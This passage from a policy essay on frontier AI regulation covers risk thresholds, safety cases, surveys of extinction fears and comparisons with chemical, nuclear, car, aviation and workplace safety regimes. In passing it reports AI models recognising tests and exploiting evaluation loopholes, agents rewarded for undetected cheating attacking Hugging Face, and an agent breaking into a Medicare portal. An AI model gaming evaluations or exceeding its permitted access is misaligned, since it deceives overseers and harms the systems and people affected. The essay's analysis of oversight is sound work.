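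OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, with its hacking abilities restricted. In the version of the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at the Critical level if its safeguards fell short. It evidently judged that its safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders could not check that judgment against a stated standard, because none of the 12 frameworks set a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent. Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, what happens next depends on whether its safeguards are adequate, and companies have been vaguer about safeguards than about capabilities.

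Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, shows how much can depend on the wording of a level. Anthropic judged that one of its levels for chemical and biological weapons had been reached but the next, CB-2, had not. It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both can be true because CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and a model could help a skilled group make a known weapon without helping it invent a new one. But for now, Anthropic itself decides when a modified pathogen counts as novel.

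Better tests would help with some of these judgments, but models are becoming too capable for existing tests to measure. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR can tell that the model's time horizon is longer than those tasks, but not whether it is 20 hours or 200.

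Tests for dangerous abilities are also better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If a model designs a working cyberattack, it clearly can do so, but if it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may not have found the right instructions and tools, or the model may have recognised the test. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations, which can make a result overstate or understate what a model can do.

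Several companies responded to this doubt in 2025 by adding safeguards to new models when tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is a sensible way to handle a capability threshold because a company doesn't have to wait for proof of danger. But as models improve, testers will be able to rule out less. If nearly every new model fails the standard, regulators will no longer be able to use it to decide which models deserve the most attention.

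### A tolerance of 1 in 10,000

Suppose a government decides to tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a particular model causes a disaster. Five experts estimate the yearly risk at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 50,000, 1 in 20,000, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 1,000. Three of these estimates are below the limit and two are above it. The numbers are invented, but a government that sets a limit could face this kind of disagreement over whether a model meets it.

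| Whose estimate counts | Yearly risk | Within the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|
| The least worried expert | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| The middle expert | 1 in 20,000 | Yes |
| The average of all five | About 1 in 3,900 | No |
| The most worried expert | 1 in 1,000 | No |

If each expert is equally likely to be correct, the government should use the average as its probability of disaster. But the most worried expert supplies 78 percent of that average. Without her estimate, it falls to about 1 in 14,000 and the model passes, so the choice of experts can determine the result.

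The burden of proof matters just as much, because it can change the decision even when the tolerance and the evidence stay the same. If the government must prove that the risk is above 1 in 10,000, it has two experts on its side and three against, so it will probably lose and the model will go ahead. But two dissenting experts may be enough to stop the model if the developer must prove that the risk is below that level.

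Experience won't resolve the disagreement soon. Even if the most worried expert is right, there is a 99.5 percent chance of getting through five years without a disaster. To be 95 percent confident from experience alone that the yearly risk was below 1 in 10,000, a regulator would need about 30,000 disaster-free years.

Actual disagreements are wider than the one in this example. Zeteo attributes to Anthropic's Evan Hubinger an estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade. Spread evenly, that is about 1 percent a year, or 100 times the tolerance in the example, though the estimate covers AI as a whole and not one model. The government would also have to say whether its tolerance applied to each developer or to the industry. If all six signatories of the White House accord each ran a separate risk of 1 in 10,000, the combined risk would be about 1 in 1,700.

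Anthropic's proposals partly settle whose estimate of the risk counts. One option in its June framework would let a government agency act if the developer's or an independent evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe, or if the developer had not properly carried out the required reviews. The agency could not act on its own assessment. The October draft would require evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and would let developers pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. In thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino describes the aim as a court order backed by an independent evaluator's assessment.

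This would make it harder for officials to invent a danger in order to punish a company they dislike. But in the example, a developer that hired one of the three less worried experts might never have to defend its model in court. Anthropic's framework addresses this problem by suggesting that the government rate evaluators and assign the best of them to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

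### What the uncertainty implies

Sceptics of regulation conclude that any threshold in law would be arbitrary and soon obsolete. There is some evidence for this. Legislators halved the casualty threshold between drafts, and Anthropic wanted to cut SB 53's compute threshold by a factor of ten within a year of supporting the bill. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that don't yet exist. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states and countries still disagree on key definitions and on whom the rules should cover.

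That is a good argument against writing an exact level of acceptable risk into a statute now, but a much weaker one against every rule. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is also arbitrary, since 28 or 32 would work about as well, but it still prevents deaths. An imperfect compute threshold can be useful in the same way if it only determines who must publish a safety plan, because including the wrong company does modest harm. The same error would be far more serious in a rule that determined who could train a model at all.

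Supporters of binding oversight infer that vague thresholds let companies decide in their own favour. A company applies some threshold every time it releases a model, even if no law sets one, so leaving the threshold undefined lets the party that profits from release choose it. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August show that companies don't always choose in their own favour. But OpenAI could have interpreted the same evidence differently, and nobody outside the company could have required it to be cautious.

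A vague law would cause the same problem. When the Commerce Department suspended Claude Fable 5, Anthropic complained that officials hadn't given it detailed written reasons. An official who can stop a model whenever a risk is "material" has much the same freedom as a company that promises to stop when help to terrorists becomes "meaningful". Vagueness is therefore a reason to specify how companies and officials make these decisions.

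Bengio and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the *evidence dilemma*. If governments act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. The sensible response depends on which mistake people can reverse. A legislature can repeal a reporting duty that proves useless, but nobody can undo the release of an engineered pathogen. A ban on development is harder to judge because it could also cause deaths by delaying medical research, and repealing it later wouldn't undo those deaths. Early rules are therefore easier to justify when they are inexpensive and easy to change, while drastic ones need stronger evidence.

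### Rules that don't need an agreed number

With disclosure duties, legislators don't have to choose an acceptable level of risk. Under SB 53, large developers must publish how they define their thresholds and summarise the results of their risk assessments. They must also publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their framework. Disclosure appeals to people who are wary of heavier regulation. Dean Ball, whose plan for private certification would shield developers from some lawsuits, has also drafted a federal statute with transparency duties for the largest developers. In the worked example, good disclosure would reveal the five estimates and which one the company had used, but it wouldn't stop the company from openly choosing the most convenient one.

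In an *if-then commitment*, a developer says in advance which safeguard must be working if a model reaches a certain capability. For example, it might promise that if a model doubles the share of novices who complete a set laboratory task, it won't release the model until independent testers have tried for 100 hours to get past the safeguards and failed. People can check whether the developer kept that promise without estimating the yearly chance of a pandemic, but someone still has to justify the choice of 100 hours. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had properly shown that its pairs of thresholds and safeguards kept the remaining risk acceptably low.

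If-then commitments also cover only dangers that someone has thought of. All 12 companies scored between 0 and 10 percent on looking for new kinds of risk. Thierer complains that rules written in advance miss unforeseen harms, and his complaint therefore applies to voluntary frameworks as much as to statutes.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Developers usually argue that the model can't do the dangerous thing, that their controls would prevent harm even if it could, or that the model is unlikely to attempt the harm. Once OpenAI declared Astra's hacking ability Critical, it could no longer argue that the model was incapable of that danger, and had to rely on its controls and on the model's behaviour.

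A safety case helps by breaking a large disagreement into smaller ones. Suppose a developer argues that there is a 1 in 10 chance each year that a capable group will try to use its model for an attack, a 1 in 50 chance that the group will get past the safeguards, and a 1 in 20 chance that the model's help will then turn an attack that would have failed into a disaster. Multiplied together, these give a yearly risk of disaster of 1 in 10,000. A reviewer who thinks the safeguards would fail 1 time in 5 gets 1 in 1,000. They disagree about only one number, which testers can investigate by attacking the safeguards. The other two numbers will remain partly guesswork, and a detailed argument can make guesswork look more precise than it is.

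Even with a safety case, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed private organisations would review whether a developer's policies and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". That definition contains no figure, so in practice the reviewers would have to choose one. This may work if they publish their reasons and apply similar standards to every developer.

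Governments could also update thresholds as the evidence changes. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It has to consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. Both considerations favour defining the thresholds by compute rather than capability. But the review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the 50-person figure could easily stay the same while the compute threshold changes several times. New York's new AI office will start recommending updates to the state's law in 2028.

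A federal agency with the power to make rules could move faster. Anthropic's June framework called for an agency to review at least once a year which developers the rules cover. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, judged rulemaking to be very strong in the FRONTIER Act and "almost nonexistent" in Anthropic's October draft. Bullock thinks a company could have a respectable reason for limiting rulemaking, since a president who disliked a particular developer could easily abuse the power to rewrite the rules. Congress could reduce that danger by making the agency publish its evidence and apply any new threshold to every developer. It could also allow changes only on a fixed schedule, but then the agency might have to wait months to respond to a sudden jump in capability.

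## Surveys and experiments on doomsday framing

Critics of doomsday framing say that the warnings are unfounded, distract people from present harms, serve the companies that issue them, and produce bad law. Any one of these complaints can be true while the others are false. For instance, a company could profit from a well-founded warning.

### How worried AI researchers are

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers about the danger since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the latest round. The answers date from December 2024, well before the breaches of 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the project invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained after the project removed people it had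 invited by mistake.

AI Impacts asked some survey respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. Others got a version limited to the next 100 years, or one about human inability to control AI. Across all three versions, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

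The median answer to the main question rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent, but this probably overstates how much researchers' fear grew. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 as soon as half of them say 10 or more. With 51 percent at or above that level, the median would have dropped back to about 5 if one respondent in 50 had given a lower answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the share giving at least 10 percent was already between 38 and 51 percent in 2023, depending on the wording.

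Nine in ten of the people invited didn't answer, and worried researchers may have been keener to do so. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI to found a non-profit for AI safety research, considered this possibility in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a discussion of the 2023 results. He supposed that worried researchers were three times as likely to respond. If they are *k* times as likely, then

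true share = observed share ÷ (observed share + *k* × (1 − observed share)).

With *k* equal to 3, the 51 percent in the latest survey falls to about 26 percent. Even after this large correction, about one researcher in four sees at least a 10 percent chance of something like extinction.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives reasons to think the bias is smaller than that. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer, 5 percent, as everyone else. The last point is the most convincing because people who have hardly thought about a subject are unlikely to fill in a survey out of alarm.

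Self-selected audiences can be far more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at an event on AI existential risk at Harvard gave a median answer of between 40 and 60 percent before it started.

### Why 10 percent is not an ordinary probability

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction the way they can check a weather forecaster's probabilities, by seeing whether it rains on about one in ten of the days she gives a 10 percent chance of rain. An extinction forecast's credibility therefore depends on whether the people making it reason consistently.

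Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a median date of 2042 for an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, Portfolio reports. They gave a median date of 2098 for an even chance that every occupation can be automated. Because occupations consist of tasks, the 56-year gap is hard to explain except as an effect of how AI Impacts phrased the questions.

Phrasing may affect the extinction estimates even more. Grace discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than under the usual wording. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, as far as she knows, and that someone who really meant one in a million would more naturally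 enter 0 than 5. Her reply is fair for the median, but if a few examples can move people that far, many of them probably had no settled figure in mind.

People can also give similar probabilities for very different outcomes. The main survey question had no time limit and covered disempowerment as well as death. AI Impacts concedes that extinction may make up only a small part of what respondents had in mind. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent was for extinction alone, within a decade. He is therefore far more pessimistic than the median researcher, although their figures look alike.

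Ten percent may simply have become the conventional estimate of existential risk from AI. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" for the next decade, but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and got a median of 10.0 percent. The answers varied much less than those of human experts. According to the paper, the models are probably repeating published polls, among other things. People read those polls too, so each new person who says 10 percent adds less evidence than the last.

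The surveys are therefore good evidence that worry about extremely bad outcomes is common among people who know the technology, not just among a few employees of AI companies, though they are weak evidence of how large the danger is.

Narrower questions avoid some of these problems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgments of 272 experts, of whom only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company. The experts rated risks anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing others' reasoning. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The definition of catastrophe included losses above $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause, so this result is not necessarily worse than the AI Impacts result.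 An earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at only about 3 percent.

### The demand for a pathway

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay in Breakthrough Journal, objects to the practice of putting a number on the chance that AI ends in disaster, known in slang as "p(doom)". Its two authors have long criticised apocalyptic claims in the environmental movement, and they say they have no special expertise in AI. They want anyone who warns of catastrophe to explain step by step how it would happen. They argue that doing so usually shows that a new risk resembles an old one, and that the remedies are less sweeping than either those raising the alarm or their critics expect.

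They apply this method well to the attack on Hugging Face. Besides the impossible tasks and the poorly secured sandbox, they blame huge computing budgets, disabled safeguards and training that had rewarded undetected cheating. Each fault has a fairly obvious remedy that doesn't depend on settling whether the agents had wills of their own.

The essay also uses a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which tried to rule out ways that AI might cause extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads to kill everyone, although hundreds of millions or even billions could die. The essay concludes that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety, which is hard to dispute. RAND found it more plausible that an AI might secretly produce enormous quantities of potent greenhouse gases. The essay reasonably asks why an AI that could take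 over that much industry couldn't also build more warheads.

The claim that every high-profile incident happened in a setting designed to test a model's limits is less convincing, because the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was supposed to be researching medical spending.

Nobody can fully meet the demand for a pathway. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the September debate, admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). This weakens the case for any particular safeguard, because an engineer can't guard against a danger that nobody can describe. But Thierer's case against early rules assumes that people can't foresee many of a new technology's harms. If he is right, the lack of a detailed scenario is little reassurance. A regulator can't design a test for dangerous abilities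 without a pathway, but it can still require companies to report what went wrong.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that a debate between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow very rich. After AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported a similar complaint about the neglect of discrimination, privacy and workers' rights.

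*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, PNAS, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total and hypotheses registered in advance. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms to society, or emphasised its benefits. Those who saw the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants also worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction.

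This is strong evidence that an individual reader can hold both worries at once. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because legislatures have limited time. A committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend that day on biased hiring software, even if its members care about both. Reading a few headlines is also different from living through months of coverage.

Experts don't seem to have fixated on extinction either. When the 272 experts named their top three concerns, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8 percent, followed by centralisation of power at 23.5 percent and disinformation at 22.1 percent. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, most of whom saw the major risks in how people use AI and how its spread affects society, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly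 40 percent still wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. The sample is small, but its answers fit the experiments, in that people who worry about misuse can also want slower development.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

In October 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, called three versions of the charge that AI companies spread fear for profit "clearly false". One version is that the warnings advertise how powerful the product is. Another is that they draw attention away from near-term harms. The most popular is that they serve regulatory capture, with AI reserved for a few large, well-connected companies.

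He first argues that experts without a stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents were mostly academics, and people who gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. AI Impacts adds some further support, since industry and university researchers both gave medians of at least 5 percent in 2023.

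Alexander also shows that the companies' leaders held these fears before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei was debating how to handle superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said he hoped competing organisations could be made to cooperate on safety, and he asked for much the same in September 2026. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" ten months before he started OpenAI.

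This evidence refutes the claim that the leaders invented the danger for commercial reasons. The rules they favour could still harm competitors, because a sincere person can also benefit from being believed. Altman wrote in 2015 that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Anyone who then founds an AI company will naturally count it among the good guys, and may sincerely support rules that shut out everyone else. Alexander's reply therefore doesn't rule out Andrew Ferguson's suspicion of "moat digging". One can test that suspicion by checking whom a proposed rule covers and what it would cost them. Anthropic's suggestion that rules should exempt small developers is some evidence against it.

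Alexander adds that such plots would be "incredibly dumb" if they were real. That seemed obvious when he wrote, since few companies advertise that their product might kill customers. But the strong demand for Anthropic's shares in November suggests that its warnings of existential risk didn't hurt it much.

Doomsday talk may also help AI companies hire. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told CityNews that doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and tempt the companies because such talk "helps them recruit certain types of folks". It could help a company recruit even if its managers fully believe what they say.

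The non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies, and one of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about one half and says that the companies could simply stop on their own. It's hard to see how that position helps any of them. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, so the series can't show how common such views are inside the companies.

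### Whether fear produces bad law

Matthew Petti's argument in *Reason* is about the effects of doomsday framing, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone is sincere. He thinks that AI companies and their most alarmed critics share a belief that superintelligence will soon replace humanity, and that this belief pushes both towards secrecy and central control. His main example is *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by several prominent people in AI safety. In the happier one, the US government puts all the AI companies under presidential control, and a benevolent AI ends up running a world government. Petti finds this dystopian, and many readers who fear extinction would agree. But because *AI 2027* isn't proposed legislation, he also needs evidence that such ideas have shaped actual rules.

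The laws passed so far give Petti's prediction little support. The casualty and damage thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are far below extinction. Both laws also make developers disclose things they could otherwise keep secret, which is the opposite of what Petti predicts. Some doomsday thinking does appear in the laws, which list a model evading its developer's control among the dangers. Some legislators may also have voted for them out of fear of extinction, but we can't tell that from the text.

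Petti has a better case against measures that didn't go through a legislature, such as the government's review of new models under a framework still unpublished in September, the suspension of Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI's limits on access to Astra's hacking abilities. All of these make AI less open or concentrate access to it. However, the main fear behind them was of cyberattacks, which have already happened, and a government that wasn't worried about superintelligence might have done the same.

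The Sanders–Casar bill is based on the fear of superintelligence, and it would go much further than existing laws. It hasn't passed, so the claim that doomsday framing produces bad law is still mostly a prediction.

### What voters are worried about

Fear of extinction is common among the public and doesn't stop people using the technology. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53 percent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Of the respondents who had used chatbots, 85 percent found them at least somewhat helpful. The 53 percent isn't comparable with the researchers' 10 percent, because respondents could take "somewhat likely" to mean almost any probability.

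Support for government action is broader still. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a survey by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 83 percent of Americans favoured regulating AI or slowing its development. That figure would include both people who want labels on fake videos and people who want every large training run to stop. More specifically, 65 percent in the same survey wanted American companies to pace development even if China didn't agree to do the same.

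The most consequential poll of 2026, the NBC exit poll at the November midterms, has the same weakness. In it, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Data centres use a lot of electricity, and people who live near them often blame them for higher bills. A voter angry about her electricity bill, a voter afraid of an engineered plague and a construction worker who wanted more data centres built would all have given the same answer. The poll shows that AI has become an important political issue, but not that voters want protection from catastrophe, or even new rules. To find out, a pollster would have to ask about bills, jobs and safety separately.

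### Whether binding rules need doomsday framing

*p(Doom) Is Stupid* rejects talk of extinction but acknowledges that AI brings real risks that governments and developers need to account for. Whether a particular rule needs a more alarming justification than that depends largely on how much the rule costs.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a duty to publish safety plans and report incidents costs $50 million a year, and that a government values each life at $10 million. A disaster that killed 10,000 people would then be a $100 billion loss, so the duty would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such a disaster by 1 in 2,000. People can argue about that figure using evidence on pathogens, cyberattacks and earlier accidents, without considering extinction.

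A ban on advanced development might cost $1 trillion a year in lost medicine, productivity and investment. That is ten times the cost of the same disaster, so the ban could never be worthwhile as protection against it. But if the danger is the death of all 8 billion people, the loss is $80,000 trillion, and the ban is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly risk by 1 in 80,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, so supporters of the ban have to rely on estimates like those in the AI Impacts survey. Almost any of those estimates could make the ban look worthwhile, even if it were a hundred times too high. This is a good reason to be wary of basing drastic rules on extinction estimates, but it has no bearing on whether a company that breaks into Medicare's systems should have to tell Medicare.

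## How self-regulation and mandatory rules worked in other industries

Frontier AI is too new for anyone to know how voluntary schemes and binding rules affect its safety over many years. Other hazardous industries have used both for decades. In a few of them, researchers have compared firms that joined a scheme, or received an inspection, with similar firms that didn't.

### Chemicals

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Its American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt. The codes covered more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results, so a company told to cut waste could arguably comply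 by using less office paper. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other American chemical firms, about 1,500 firms in total, from 1987 to 1996. It weighted the toxic emissions that plants must report under federal law by how dangerous each chemical is, then compared each plant's total with the amount predicted from its size and line of business. The firms that joined were dirtier than their peers at the start and improved no faster afterwards. In the simplest models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after allowing for fixed differences between firms,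 partly because few firms joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look worse at the start. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise large cuts even if it had done no better than a nonmember.

Comparing members with non-members is difficult because firms choose whether to join. If companies with hard-to-clean plants join in search of help, the scheme will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) addressed this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join, which would make its Louisiana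 plant a member without directly changing that plant's pollution. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to equivalent plants outside the scheme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so membership offset nearly four years of that decline. The estimate assumes that cleaner methods don't spread from one of a firm's plants to another.

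The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much better result for accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members had more of these than non-members, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12, but they also ran more dangerous plants. After adjusting for that and for firms' reasons for joining, the researchers estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69 percent reduction.

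This estimate is shaky. It implies that without the scheme, members would have had 4.3 accidents per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate for non-members. The estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level, and the researchers found no clear effect on fatal accidents. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

Membership in Responsible Care could reduce accidents without reducing pollution, because a firm gains much more from preventing accidents. An explosion injures its workers, damages its plant and raises its insurance costs. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that preventing one is also fairly cheap, since it depends heavily on senior managers' attention. Responsible Care made chief executives sign annual safety reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new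 equipment and mostly benefits people outside the firm, and the law didn't regulate several of the pollutants. So the scheme seems to have helped firms do what was already in their interest. If the same held for AI, voluntary practice would protect against errors that annoy customers better than it would protect other people from harm.

Responsible Care also helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others after the program was formed. Fewer or milder accidents might explain part of this. But King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a shared reputation by influencing public opinion without fixing the underlying problem.

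All of these results describe the scheme before 2002, when it began to require certification by outsiders.

### Nuclear power

American nuclear utilities built a much stricter scheme. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the utilities that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers on loan from other utilities. The team watches the operators at work and grades the plant. INPO then shares the grades at a meeting of the utilities' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know about it.

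The executives also had a financial reason to care how well other utilities ran their plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident at one reactor exhausts its owner's insurance, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute to the damages. The industry's mutual insurer also takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. If a utility ignored these pressures, INPO could go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO went to the NRC twice, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

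Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, and the record fits his view. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, which indicate that something has gone wrong, fell from about seven a year at a typical reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. But every operator joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that schemes in concentrated industries are generally hard to evaluate for this reason. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and nobody can say how much INPO and the NRC each contributed to the improvement. INPO also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage in years of inspections.

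### Cars

In 1998 the European car makers' association promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter below the 1995 level. The European Commission accepted this in place of a law and warned that it would propose one if the car makers missed the target. Emissions fell, but new cars sold in the European Union in 2008 still averaged about 154 grams. The target applied to the association as a whole, so no manufacturer had its own target.

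A binding regulation followed in 2009. It gave each manufacturer a target designed to bring the average down to 130 grams by 2015, and fined those that exceeded it for each excess gram on every car. The average fell below 130 two years early and was about 120 in 2015. Emissions had fallen by roughly 2.5 grams a year from 1995 to 2008, then fell by nearly 5 grams a year over the next seven years.

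This before-and-after comparison has no control group, and in the same years a recession and new national taxes pushed buyers towards smaller cars. The official figures also came from laboratory tests, which manufacturers learned to exploit. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that emissions on the road were less than 10 percent above the official figure in 2001 but about 40 percent above it by 2015. A good part of the apparent improvement under the binding rule therefore showed up only in laboratory tests.

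Volkswagen went further with another pollutant, nitrogen oxides. Its diesel cars carried software that recognised an official test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. AI developers may also get test results that don't reflect real use, even if nobody intends it, because models increasingly distinguish the two. Fining a company based on a test score gives it a strong reason to improve the score, whether or not that makes the product safer.

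### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether to certify a new aircraft. It doesn't have enough staff or expertise to check every part, so it has long let some of the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. David Sanger's remark that Boeing can't certify its own planes is therefore true of the final decision but misleading about the work behind it.

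Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual, and FAA officials didn't fully understand how powerful it had become. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. A congressional investigation later criticised the FAA for delegating too much of its safety checking to Boeing. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the responding employees who did this checking said they had perceived undue pressure.

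Neither binding rules nor market incentives prevented the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which is a difficulty for both sides of the AI debate. The FAA could have refused to approve the plane, but it depended on Boeing for its knowledge of it. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid the crashes, which cost it more than $20 billion. Still, the crashes don't prove that delegating certification work to manufacturers is always a mistake. Large American passenger airlines had no fatal crash from 2010 to 2018, while the FAA was delegating heavily. In 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and it introduced civil penalties for interfering with them.

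The closest parallel in AI is an outside auditor who relies on the developer for information, and current audits go no further than that. An audit law could easily reproduce the FAA's problem if the officials supervising the auditors knew too little to question them.

### Workplace inspections

The best evidence on what enforcement achieves comes from workplace safety, because California inspects some workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that weren't inspected. The inspected firms later had about 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury compensation costs. The researchers detected no effect on employment, sales, credit ratings or firm survival.

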